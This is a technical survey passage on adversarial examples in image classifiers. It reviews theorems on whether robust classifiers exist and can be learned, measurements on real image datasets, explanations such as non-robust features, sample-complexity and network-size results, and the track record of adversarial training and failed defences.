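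Errors and robustness are probably not linked so tightly in real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 percent of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59. For an ordinary network with a similar error rate, the average distance was 1.3. Geometry therefore allows a digit classifier to be about five times as robust as that network, even if its error rate is no lower.

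*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) counts any change in a classifier's answer as adversarial, whether or not either answer was right. The paper assumes that a smooth function generates the pictures from a list of normally distributed random numbers, as some image-generating networks do. If the list is long and the function is smooth enough, every classifier will change its answer on most pictures after a relatively small alteration. With a list of 100 numbers and a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the paper estimates that for a quarter of the pictures, an alteration no larger than 10 percent of the picture's length (its distance from an all-black picture) is enough to change the classifier's answer.

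That limit is far above the alterations that fool real networks. On the same measure, an alteration of about 0.02 percent fooled ordinary networks, and 0.2 percent fooled one with adversarial training. If the true limit is close to 10 percent, the best network tested could become about fifty times more robust before reaching it. The theorem also applies to people, so Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes don't fool people, no smooth function of many random numbers can describe natural images.

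### Robust classifiers for localised classes

Theorems that assume widely spread data may simply not apply to photographs. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They proved that at least one class must be localised, meaning that nearly all of its members lie in a region of tiny volume. (They call such classes "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure makes trouble for classes that are spread out.)

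Suppose that the data have n dimensions and lie within distance 1 of the centre, and that a classifier's error under changes of up to ε is at most δ. Then, for some class, at least a fraction 1 − δ of its members lie in a region that takes up at most exp(−nε) of the volume the classifier assigns to that class. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, this is less than one part in 10¹³³. The region is this small because a robust classifier must surround its classes with a safety margin, and in high dimensions almost all the volume lies in that margin.

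Besides localisation, Pal and colleagues require the classes' regions to be far enough apart, because two localised classes might occupy the same tiny region. Suppose each class has a region that contains all but a share δ of its members, and at most a share γ of any class lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then a classifier exists whose error under changes of up to ε is at most δ + γ. One can build it by giving each class's label to every point within ε of that class's region and then dealing with the small overlaps.

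They illustrate this on a high-dimensional sphere, where the earlier theorems seem especially strong. One class is crowded around a point P, with its members equally likely to be at any distance from P up to 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut along the boundary separates the two. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across the cut, and hardly any members of the second class are close enough to cross it. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here because the density at P is infinite.

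The reply shows that the inevitability theorems don't rule out robust classifiers. It doesn't show that photographs satisfy the stronger condition, and it gives no general method for finding a robust classifier where one exists.

### Measurements on real images

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using three collections of images: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to sort by which of ten programs made them. They also correct a misprint in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, where the published exponent is −2πr² but the proof gives −πr².

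To estimate how much space a class occupies, they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. They wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of dimensions and a larger λ means a more localised class. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. The other collections showed the same trend.

At 32 by 32 pixels, a λ of 0.80 means that a class fills about one part in 10¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube. Its U is then at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷, but the guarantee at r = 1 requires a U below 145. The theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only for changes averaging at least about 129 grey levels, which is half the brightness range and would wreck any picture. The estimate of λ is rough, because there were too few images to measure a box in so many dimensions and the researchers had to add flipped, cropped and filtered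 copies. But even if λ were a hundred times smaller, U would still be far above 145.

This is good evidence that real images violate the theorem's assumptions, but it doesn't show that a robust classifier exists, because the classes may not be far enough apart. Much of the localisation is shared by all images in a collection. For food images at 32 by 32 pixels, the average λ was 0.82 for a single class and 0.65 for the whole collection.

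Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked real networks. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes and trained four kinds of network on each size. They trained each kind with no defence, with adversarial training, and with two methods of cleaning up the picture before classification, for a total of 192 networks. For each network, they measured the change needed to fool it on 90 percent of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table gives the typical change per number, in grey levels out of 255, for the most robust network in each case.

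| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Attacks became easier as the pictures became larger, although localisation also increased. The reported mean squared change needed for an attack fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated pictures. Forcing the network to give one particular wrong label was not much harder, and took two to four times the mean squared change on average.

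This trend can't be a limit on every classifier. An engineer could shrink a large picture by averaging blocks of pixels and give the result to the network for small pictures. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this combination should be roughly as robust per pixel as the network for small pictures is on its own. It would lose some accuracy, because networks for small pictures typically made more mistakes on unaltered pictures. The easier attacks at high resolution therefore probably result from how networks use the extra detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

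### Explanations in the network and its training

One possible cause of adversarial examples is present before training begins. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that for almost any random choice of a network's parameters, a small change to a given input reverses the sign of the output. In a task with two labels, that sign determines which label the network gives. (A ReLU is a common unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.)

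This happens because such a network behaves almost linearly near any input, so tiny changes to many of the input's values add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues prove that this near-linearity arises without any training. Because the weights are random, their contributions largely cancel and the output is small. For an input with d values, a change of about 1/√d of the input's length is enough to bring the output to zero. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about a quarter of one percent.

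Their result covers networks with a fixed number of layers. If the number of layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network gives nearly the same output whatever the inputs are, so it has no adversarial examples but is also useless. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the work to the networks most often used for images. Bartlett and colleagues don't know whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour, so the result explains why networks are vulnerable before training but not why they should remain so.

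A rival explanation is that adversarial examples come from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain faint patterns that people ignore but that help predict the right label. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, and an attacker can then alter the faint ones.

A feature here is any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker changes each input, within the perturbation set, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered inputs but not robustly useful.

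Their best-known experiment tests whether such features exist in real photographs. They took a picture, say of a dog, chose another class at random, say "cat", and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although to a person it still looked like a dog. They did this to a whole training set and trained a new network on the result. Yet the new network classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy.

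The faint alterations were almost the only thing that connected the training pictures to their labels, so the new network must have learned about cats from patterns in them that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. In another version of the experiment, the new labels followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. The network still did well, even though the visible shapes were now consistently paired with the wrong label. These results also help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since both have probably learned the same faint patterns.

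Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with considerable robust accuracy. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, and changing the data can reduce it, although removing predictive features may lower clean accuracy.

These experiments are strong evidence that non-robust features cause some adversarial examples. They don't cause all of them, because Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features. It is also debatable how much the features reveal about the world. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested them with self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabeled pictures. Robust features worked almost as well as ordinary images, but non-robust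 features were nearly useless. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

If any of these explanations is right, the cause is something designers can change, such as the network's form, its data or its training goal. None of them implies that a robust classifier is impossible.

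### Does human vision prove that robustness is possible?

People recognise pictures that have fooled networks, and Pal and colleagues take this as evidence that robust classifiers exist for natural images. They describe people as very good, but not perfect, at recognising images that have been slightly changed.

People do not seem to be entirely immune, since some adversarial images also fool them at a brief glance, although a longer look might correct the mistake. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given each adversarial image. They did much better than chance on most of the images, so people can evidently perceive something of what misleads the machine. This is weaker evidence against human robustness than the brief-glance results, because people can guess a computer's mistake without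 making it themselves.

A greater difficulty is that nobody has tested people against attacks as thorough as those used on networks. An attacker who knows a network's parameters can calculate which change to each pixel will most increase the network's error. No one can do this for a brain, so researchers have to show people images designed to fool machines. Measured human robustness is therefore only an upper bound on true robustness, as is the measured robustness of a network tested with a weak attack. Perhaps a better search would find small changes that fool people too.

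For ordinary photographs, however, it would be hard to call the result an adversarial example. The right label for a picture of a dog is the one that people give it when they look carefully. If a small change led nearly everyone to see a cat, even after a long look, we would probably say that it was now a picture of a cat, and the stricter definitions would not count this as a failure. Everyday experience suggests that small changes rarely alter people's considered judgement, except when a picture was already ambiguous. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a classifier with a low error rate under small changes exists for ordinary photographs, but not that its error rate could be zero.

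This argument works only where human judgement determines the right answer. It doesn't apply to a task such as identifying which program generated a picture, where the right answer depends on where the file came from and the clues may be too faint for people to see. Networks were easiest to fool on this task in the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. At the highest resolution, a typical change of less than half a grey level was enough.

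## Whether a robust network can be learned: samples, size and computation

Human vision suggests that a robust classifier exists for ordinary photographs, but training one might require more examples than anyone can collect, a larger network than anyone has built, or more computation than any computer can perform. A robust classifier might also be less accurate. Theorists have constructed tasks where these obstacles arise, but whether engineers face them too depends on how closely their own tasks resemble the constructed ones.

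### A task where robustness needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task with two classes centred on opposite points, θ and −θ. Each input is a list of d numbers, made by adding random noise to the centre of its class. Suppose d is 10,000, every number in θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Each number in an input is then only weak evidence of its class, but all 10,000 together are strong evidence.

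A learner that has seen one example from the class of θ can classify a new input by the sign of the input's dot product with that example. This classifier is right more than 99 percent of the time, but it is wrong almost every time if an attacker can change every number in the input by up to ε = 0.5.

The weakness comes from noise in the template. As in the attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker can shift the total by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. Weights copied from one example are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4, while the numbers in θ have size 1. Averaging several examples cancels much of the noise, and here averaging about ten gives a robust accuracy of roughly 99 percent. If d grows, and the noise grows with it so that one example is still only just enough for ordinary accuracy, the number of examples needed for robustness rises roughly as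 ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm needs nearly the same number of examples to learn a robust classifier. With few examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a faint pattern, because noise hides most of the signal. An attacker can subtract this pattern from every new input of one class and add it to every new input of the other. To anyone who knows only the training examples, the two classes then look the same, so any classifier is right about half the time. With more examples, the estimate becomes stronger, until the attacker can no longer cancel it with changes of the permitted size.

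The number of examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the data, however. In another task by Schmidt and colleagues, every number in an input is exactly +1 or −1. A classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding, and one example is again enough for robustness. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training examples a network needed to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

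On those photographs, an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all of its training pictures but only 47 percent of new ones. It correctly classified about 87 percent of unaltered new pictures. The network was therefore large enough to be robust on the pictures it had seen. Its weaker robustness on new pictures fits the theory that it had too few training examples, although a better training method might also have closed the gap.

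### How many examples are enough for any distribution

Schmidt and colleagues analysed particular distributions. Learning theorists also look for guarantees that hold for any distribution, and these depend on how flexible the learner's class of rules is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the largest number k such that, for some set of k inputs, the class contains a rule for each of the 2ᵏ ways to label them.

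A threshold rule labels a number "+" if it is above some threshold and "−" otherwise. Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1 because they can give a single number either label, but can't label a smaller number "+" and a larger one "−". Straight cuts through the centre of d-dimensional space have a VC dimension of d. If a class has VC dimension V and contains a perfect rule, about V/e examples are enough to learn a rule with an error rate of e, and some distributions require about that many.

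Montasser and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning. The usual method picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest robust mistakes on the training examples, where a robust mistake means that some allowed change to the example leads to a wrong answer. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 in which this method, or any other that must pick a rule from the class, can leave a large robust error however many examples it gets.

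The rules in such a class have hidden flaws next to some of the inputs. A rule may have no flaws near the training examples and many near other inputs, and a learner cannot tell from the training examples which rules are safe elsewhere. But in the basic construction no two rules share a flaw, so a majority vote among three of them has none. This vote is a rule outside the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that learners allowed to return such a combination can always succeed if V is finite. Their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in V, though, and for seven years nobody knew whether robust learning needed that many.

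The usual method may also fail only rarely. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives an extra condition under which a learner can safely pick a rule from the class and conjectures that most natural classes and perturbation sets meet it.

### Letting robust learners vote

Two papers settled the question within weeks of each other. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that about V/e examples are enough to reach a robust error of e if the class contains a perfectly robust rule. Ordinary learning needs the same number, up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved a matching result for classes without a perfectly robust rule, where the learner has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the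 class.

Both papers use bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains many models on random selections of the data and lets them vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, the learner works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each training example and keep those that land heads.
2. Find the rule in the class that makes the fewest robust mistakes on the examples kept.
3. Repeat with new coin tosses to collect many rules.
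4. Give each new input the label that most of the rules choose.

The vote helps because an attacker has to find a single altered input that fools most of the rules, rather than a different one for each rule.

To prove the bound, Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out one training example at a time, much as in the argument for the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose the rules trained without example i vote for the wrong label on z, an altered version of that example. Then at least half of these rules are wrong about z. Every rule trained with example i is right about z, because a perfectly robust rule exists and the learner therefore correctly labels every altered version of the examples it trains on. So any rule that is wrong about z must have been trained without example i.

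If q of the training examples are vulnerable in this way, at least one rule in sixteen makes mistakes on a fifth or more of their altered versions. Each such pattern of mistakes identifies at least q/5 examples that the coin tosses left out. The coin tosses leave out any particular set of q/5 examples with a probability of only 2 to the power −q/5, so the number of different patterns must grow exponentially with q. But a class of VC dimension V can produce only about qⱽ patterns when q is large. These conditions cannot both hold if q exceeds 60V, so at most 60V examples are vulnerable.

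A new input is in the same position as a training example that the learner left out. The average probability that an attacker can fool the vote on a new input is therefore at most about 60V/n, where n is the number of training examples. With V = 100 and 60,000 examples, this bound is 10 percent.

### Why both results can be true

These theorems are compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robustness can need many more examples than accuracy, because the theorems compare robust and ordinary learning when the distribution is as hard as possible. In that case, ordinary learning already needs about V/e examples, and robust learning needs at most a constant multiple of that.

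The task Schmidt and colleagues studied is unusually easy for ordinary learning. Linear classifiers through the origin in 10,000 dimensions have a VC dimension V of 10,000, so guaranteeing 1 percent error for every distribution takes about a million examples, up to a constant factor. This task needs only one example for ordinary accuracy and about ten for robustness. On an easy task, robustness can therefore take many times more examples than ordinary accuracy and still take far fewer than the general guarantee.

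Bubeck and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 for tasks where a robust classifier exists among a limited number of candidates. The number of training examples needed to learn it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which they took as evidence that a lack of data is not the main reason for adversarial examples.

The 2026 theorems guarantee less for real networks than their main result suggests, because the learner has to know the perturbation set in advance and find the rule with the fewest robust mistakes. Finding that rule is a hard optimisation problem that adversarial training solves only approximately. Montasser proved that, for some classes, a learner that relies on this step must solve the problem at least 2ⱽ⁺¹ − 1 times (2,047 times for V = 10), however many examples it has. Ordinary learning needs to solve the corresponding simpler problem only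 three times. For many natural classes, such as straight cuts, the number of times a robust learner must solve its problem grows only in proportion to V.

Even then, the guaranteed error falls only as V/n, the VC dimension divided by the number of training examples. Halving it takes twice as many examples, and reducing it to one in a billion takes at least a billion times V examples, up to a constant factor. For large networks the guarantee is often empty, because their VC dimension is typically at least as large as their number of parameters, which may exceed the number of training examples. Large networks may still be robust, since real data may be much easier than the worst case. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote among adversarially trained networks generalizes better to new inputs, which the theorem doesn't settle.

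### When accuracy depends on faint clues

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no method can avoid such a loss, even with unlimited data.

Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and contains one strong clue and d faint ones. The strong clue equals the right label with probability p = 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. Each faint clue is a random number with standard deviation 1 and mean η for class +1 or −η for class −1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single faint clue is almost useless, but the sign of their average matches the right label more than 99.8 percent of the time.

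An attacker who can change every number by 2η, or 0.06, can make the faint clues look exactly like those of the other class. The strong clue is too large for such a change to matter. A classifier that uses only the strong clue therefore has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 95 percent.

A classifier with a clean accuracy of 99 percent is wrong on only 1 percent of unaltered inputs. The strong clue points the wrong way on 5 percent of them, where it conflicts with the faint clues, so the classifier must follow the faint clues in at least four fifths of these conflicts. After the attack, the strong clue is right and the faint ones are wrong on 95 percent of inputs. These conflicts look exactly like the natural ones, so the classifier still follows the faint clues at least four fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer.

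Its robust accuracy is thus at most a fifth of 95 percent, or 19 percent. (It could gain a little on the remaining inputs by contradicting both kinds of clue, but it would lose more clean accuracy by doing so.) In general, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p / (1 − p) × δ.

A clean accuracy of 96 percent allows a robust accuracy of up to 76 percent, so giving up the last few points of clean accuracy allows a large gain in robust accuracy.

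The theorem depends on p being less than 1. If the strong clue were always right, a classifier could be both perfect and robust, so there must be some inputs that can be labelled correctly only from the faint clues. Photographs labelled by people probably include few such inputs, because people decide the label from what they can see. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks may beat people on some tests because they use clues that people ignore, and a robust network would have to give these up. The conflict between accuracy and robustness is easier to imagine when the task is to identify which program generated a picture.

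### Are real classes far apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off is not inherent in common image datasets. They proved that if any two inputs from different classes differ by at least 2r, a classifier that labels each input by its nearest class is perfectly accurate and resists every change smaller than r. The gap allows a safety margin around each class, as in the construction by Pal and colleagues.

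They measured the distance between each picture and the closest picture with a different label, and the table gives the smallest distance in each collection. The distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet groups a selection of ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

| Images | Typical ε in experiments | Closest two training pictures | Closest test and training picture |
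|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is greater than 2ε. Yang and colleagues did leave out a handful of pictures, such as duplicates that carried two different labels.

The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in high dimensions almost any random sample passes this test. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, each input has 10,000 faint clues. Two inputs will nearly always differ by several units in at least one clue, while the attacker needs changes of only 0.06. A large sample from that task would therefore appear well separated, although no classifier for it can be both highly accurate and robust. The proof requires a gap between the complete classes, including all the pictures that nobody has collected.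 A finite sample can't easily establish that such a gap exists, although it can reveal that the classes overlap.

The measurement does show that contradictory labels and near-identical pictures don't prevent robustness on these test sets. Yang and colleagues also built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the collections, as a proof of concept. They found that networks trained with standard robust methods performed much better on training pictures than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage overfitting, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved both clean and robust accuracy. At least part of the accuracy that robust networks lose therefore comes from how people train them.

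### How many parameters a smooth network needs

A network may also be too small to be robust. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit change in its input. If the constant is small, an attacker has to change the input a lot to change the output much.

They proved that a network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples with d numbers each has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

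√(nd / p),

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise. With p close to n, which is roughly enough to fit the labels, the constant is at least about √d, or 55 for a small colour picture with 3,072 numbers. To bring it down to about 1, the network needs about nd parameters, or 3,072 for every training picture.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the data. By concentration of measure, a smooth function takes almost the same value on most inputs, so it can't easily be near +1 on many of them and near −1 on many others. The probability that it matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For at least one of them to fit the data, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

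A simple construction shows that about nd parameters can be enough to fit the training data smoothly. It stores each training example and places a smooth bump around it whose height is the example's label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. But this function is a lookup table and may be useless on new inputs. The law is therefore about fitting training data smoothly, and a network that satisfies it may still not be robust on other inputs.

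Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on 60,000 handwritten digits. Robust accuracy had jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95 percent at three million. The digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension of between 15 and 150 and predicted that one to ten million parameters would be needed. They predicted that robust networks for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks already trained for robustness on it had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called this comparison "highly speculative", since nobody knows the effective dimension of photographs, and the experiments measured robustness on new pictures rather than the Lipschitz constant.

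The law applies only when the labels are noisy and the network fits them more closely than the best possible predictor would. Without noise, a small smooth network might fit the data perfectly. Developers can also stop training before the network starts to fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point to experiments in which stopping early helped. The law also requires the inputs to show concentration of measure, at least within separate groups, and it is unclear how well photographs meet this condition.

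### Extensions of the law in 2026

A large Lipschitz constant doesn't always make a classifier fragile. The constant measures the network's slope at its steepest point, which may be far from any real input. Multiplying all the outputs by ten also raises the constant tenfold without changing any labels. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. It proves that a classifier that fits noisy data closely and keeps this distance large again needs about nd parameters. In the paper's experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger distances. The theorem still requires concentration of measure, and it covers only the average distance, so some inputs may be easy to attack even if the average is large.

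*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) had already dropped the assumption about concentration, but its limit is much weaker. For arbitrary data within a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant need only grow as n to the power 1/d. With 60,000 images of digits and d = 784, this is about 1.01, so the limit rules out almost nothing. In *Does Order Matter* (2026), More, Das and colleagues used this result to connect the law with performance on new inputs. They showed that if a smooth function fits noisy labels too closely, its robust loss on the training data can be low, but its robust loss on new data can't fall below the level of the noise. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't ensure robustness on new inputs.

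*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) includes a version of the original law with explicit constants. The Lipschitz constant is at least

(ε / 512) × √(nd / (cQ)),

where ε is now the amount by which the squared error falls below the noise level, c describes how strongly the data concentrate, and Q takes the place of the number of parameters. With ε = 0.1, this exceeds 1 only if nd is more than 26 million times cQ, and the theorem requires over two million examples for 95 percent confidence. The proven limit therefore says little about networks of practical size. The law is more useful for how the required size grows with the data than for the number of parameters in a particular network.

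### Tasks that are possible but infeasible

Even with enough examples and a large enough network, training may take too long. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a linear classifier has good ordinary accuracy and a robust classifier exists that resists large changes to the input. A modest number of examples is enough, in principle, to identify the robust classifier. But a broad family of algorithms would need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the input dimension d to find a classifier that resists even small changes.

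The family consists of statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data, each known to limited precision. It includes most common learning methods, such as gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting them step by step.

The robust clue in this task lies in a few secret directions within a high-dimensional space. Along these directions the two classes are far apart, but their averages, variances and many further statistics match those of random noise. All other directions contain only noise. An algorithm that uses averages gets almost no information about where the secret directions are, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the dimension. Ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve because the inputs also contain a more visible clue, which an attacker can overwrite.

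Algorithms outside this family might avoid this obstacle. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a task for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can find one, if a standard assumption in cryptography is true. The robust classifier can withstand changes about as large as the inputs themselves, so even a very robust classifier can be infeasible to find.

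These theorems prove that the obstacle can exist, but not that it exists for photographs or speech, because they use tasks designed to hide the robust clue, as a cipher hides a message. The shape of a dog isn't hidden this way, and children learn to recognise it without exponential effort. Computational limits can also help a defender, as *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* first proved.

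### Stable networks that training cannot find

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, proved a different kind of barrier, which comes from choosing the size of a network before training. They consider networks of ReLU units with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of units in each. For certain tasks and a large enough amount of data, three things are true with high probability:

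- Some network of the chosen size labels all the training and test data correctly.
- Every network of that size fails on some of these data after a tiny change to at most two numbers in the input, and the same change works for many inputs.
- A network of another size labels all the data correctly and is also stable under small changes.

Roughly, solving these tasks stably requires a network to switch its answer more often than its size allows. A network of fixed size can still get the labels right by relying on a faint clue in the data, which is much easier, but an attacker can then change that clue. Adversarial training doesn't help, because the theorem covers every network of the chosen size, however it was trained. More data can make matters worse, because the stable solution then needs an even larger network.

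Bastounis and colleagues conclude that developers must let the size of a network depend on the data. They don't claim that the problem is unsolvable. Developers already build larger networks when they have more data, although they rarely choose the size to improve stability.

The theorem's other conditions are also far from practice. The amount of data it requires grows at least as fast as the product of the numbers of units in the hidden layers, raised to the power 1.5. If an unspecified constant is set to 1, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units needs about 32,000 examples, but a network with three such layers needs more than 30 trillion. With the same constant, 10,000 training examples and a 10 percent chance that the guarantee fails, the stable network is guaranteed to resist changes only up to about 10⁻²⁰, while one grey level in a photograph is 0.004. Inputs from different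 classes in the theorem's tasks can also be extremely close together, whereas the closest CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels differ by 0.212. The theorem is a valid objection to the claim that adversarial training must work if a stable network exists, but it doesn't explain why particular image classifiers fail.

Training searches for a network with nearly minimal loss. In a second theorem, Bastounis and colleagues prove that in some cases such networks exist but no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute one with a probability greater than one half. Proving that a suitable network exists therefore doesn't guarantee a way to find it. The theorem covers specially chosen problems and doesn't give the chance of success on ordinary ones.

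In medical imaging, where a network turns a scanner's measurements into a picture, Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen studied the same gap between a network existing and an algorithm being able to compute it. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) reports that, in their analysis, algorithms can compute suitable networks under some conditions but not others. It attributes instabilities in earlier networks to their failure to account for the scanner's blind spots, which are changes to the picture that leave the measurements the same. A network has to fill these in from its training data. Training cannot recover what the scanner did not record, but extra measurements can shrink the blind spots.

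## What a decade of defences has achieved for image classifiers and game players

The theorems do not rule out robust classifiers, and this section examines how close engineers have come to building one. The longest record is for classifying the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### Adversarial training

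Most of the progress comes from adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. If w stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss and U(x) for the perturbation set, training tries to solve

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in U(x) of L(w, x′, y) ].

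The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful allowed change to a picture. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. One training step on one picture goes as follows:

1. Start from a random picture within the allowed distance of the original.
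2. Calculate, for each number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every number by 2 grey levels in the harmful direction, then pull back any number that is now more than 8 levels from its original value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting picture.

Suppose a number is 100 in the original picture and 103 at the random start, and raising it always increases the loss. It moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which the limit cuts back to 108. Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds of this attack, and ten are now common. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a training step with ten rounds takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

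The search may miss the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. For each picture, the runs ended at different altered versions, but all did very similar damage, as measured by the loss. This is reassuring, although it can't exclude a rare, more harmful change that the search never finds.

On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks correctly classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design with ordinary training. It correctly classified 56.1 percent of images under a one-round attack and 45.8 percent under a twenty-round attack. Training against the one-round attack alone gave no resistance to longer ones. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every picture the same label when trained against a strong attack. Mądry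 and colleagues nevertheless concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Many other defences of the time looked better than they were because their inventors tested them with weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70 percent accuracy against changes to each pixel of up to 0.7 of the brightness range. A change of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could really achieve this.

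A subtler problem is gradient masking. The attack described above follows the slope of the loss uphill, so a defence that flattens or scrambles this slope makes the search fail. The adversarial examples still exist, though, and an attacker who knows about the defence can often get around it by replacing the scrambled part with a smooth approximation. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of how researchers test robustness, reports that Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single conference in 2018 after identifying this weakness.

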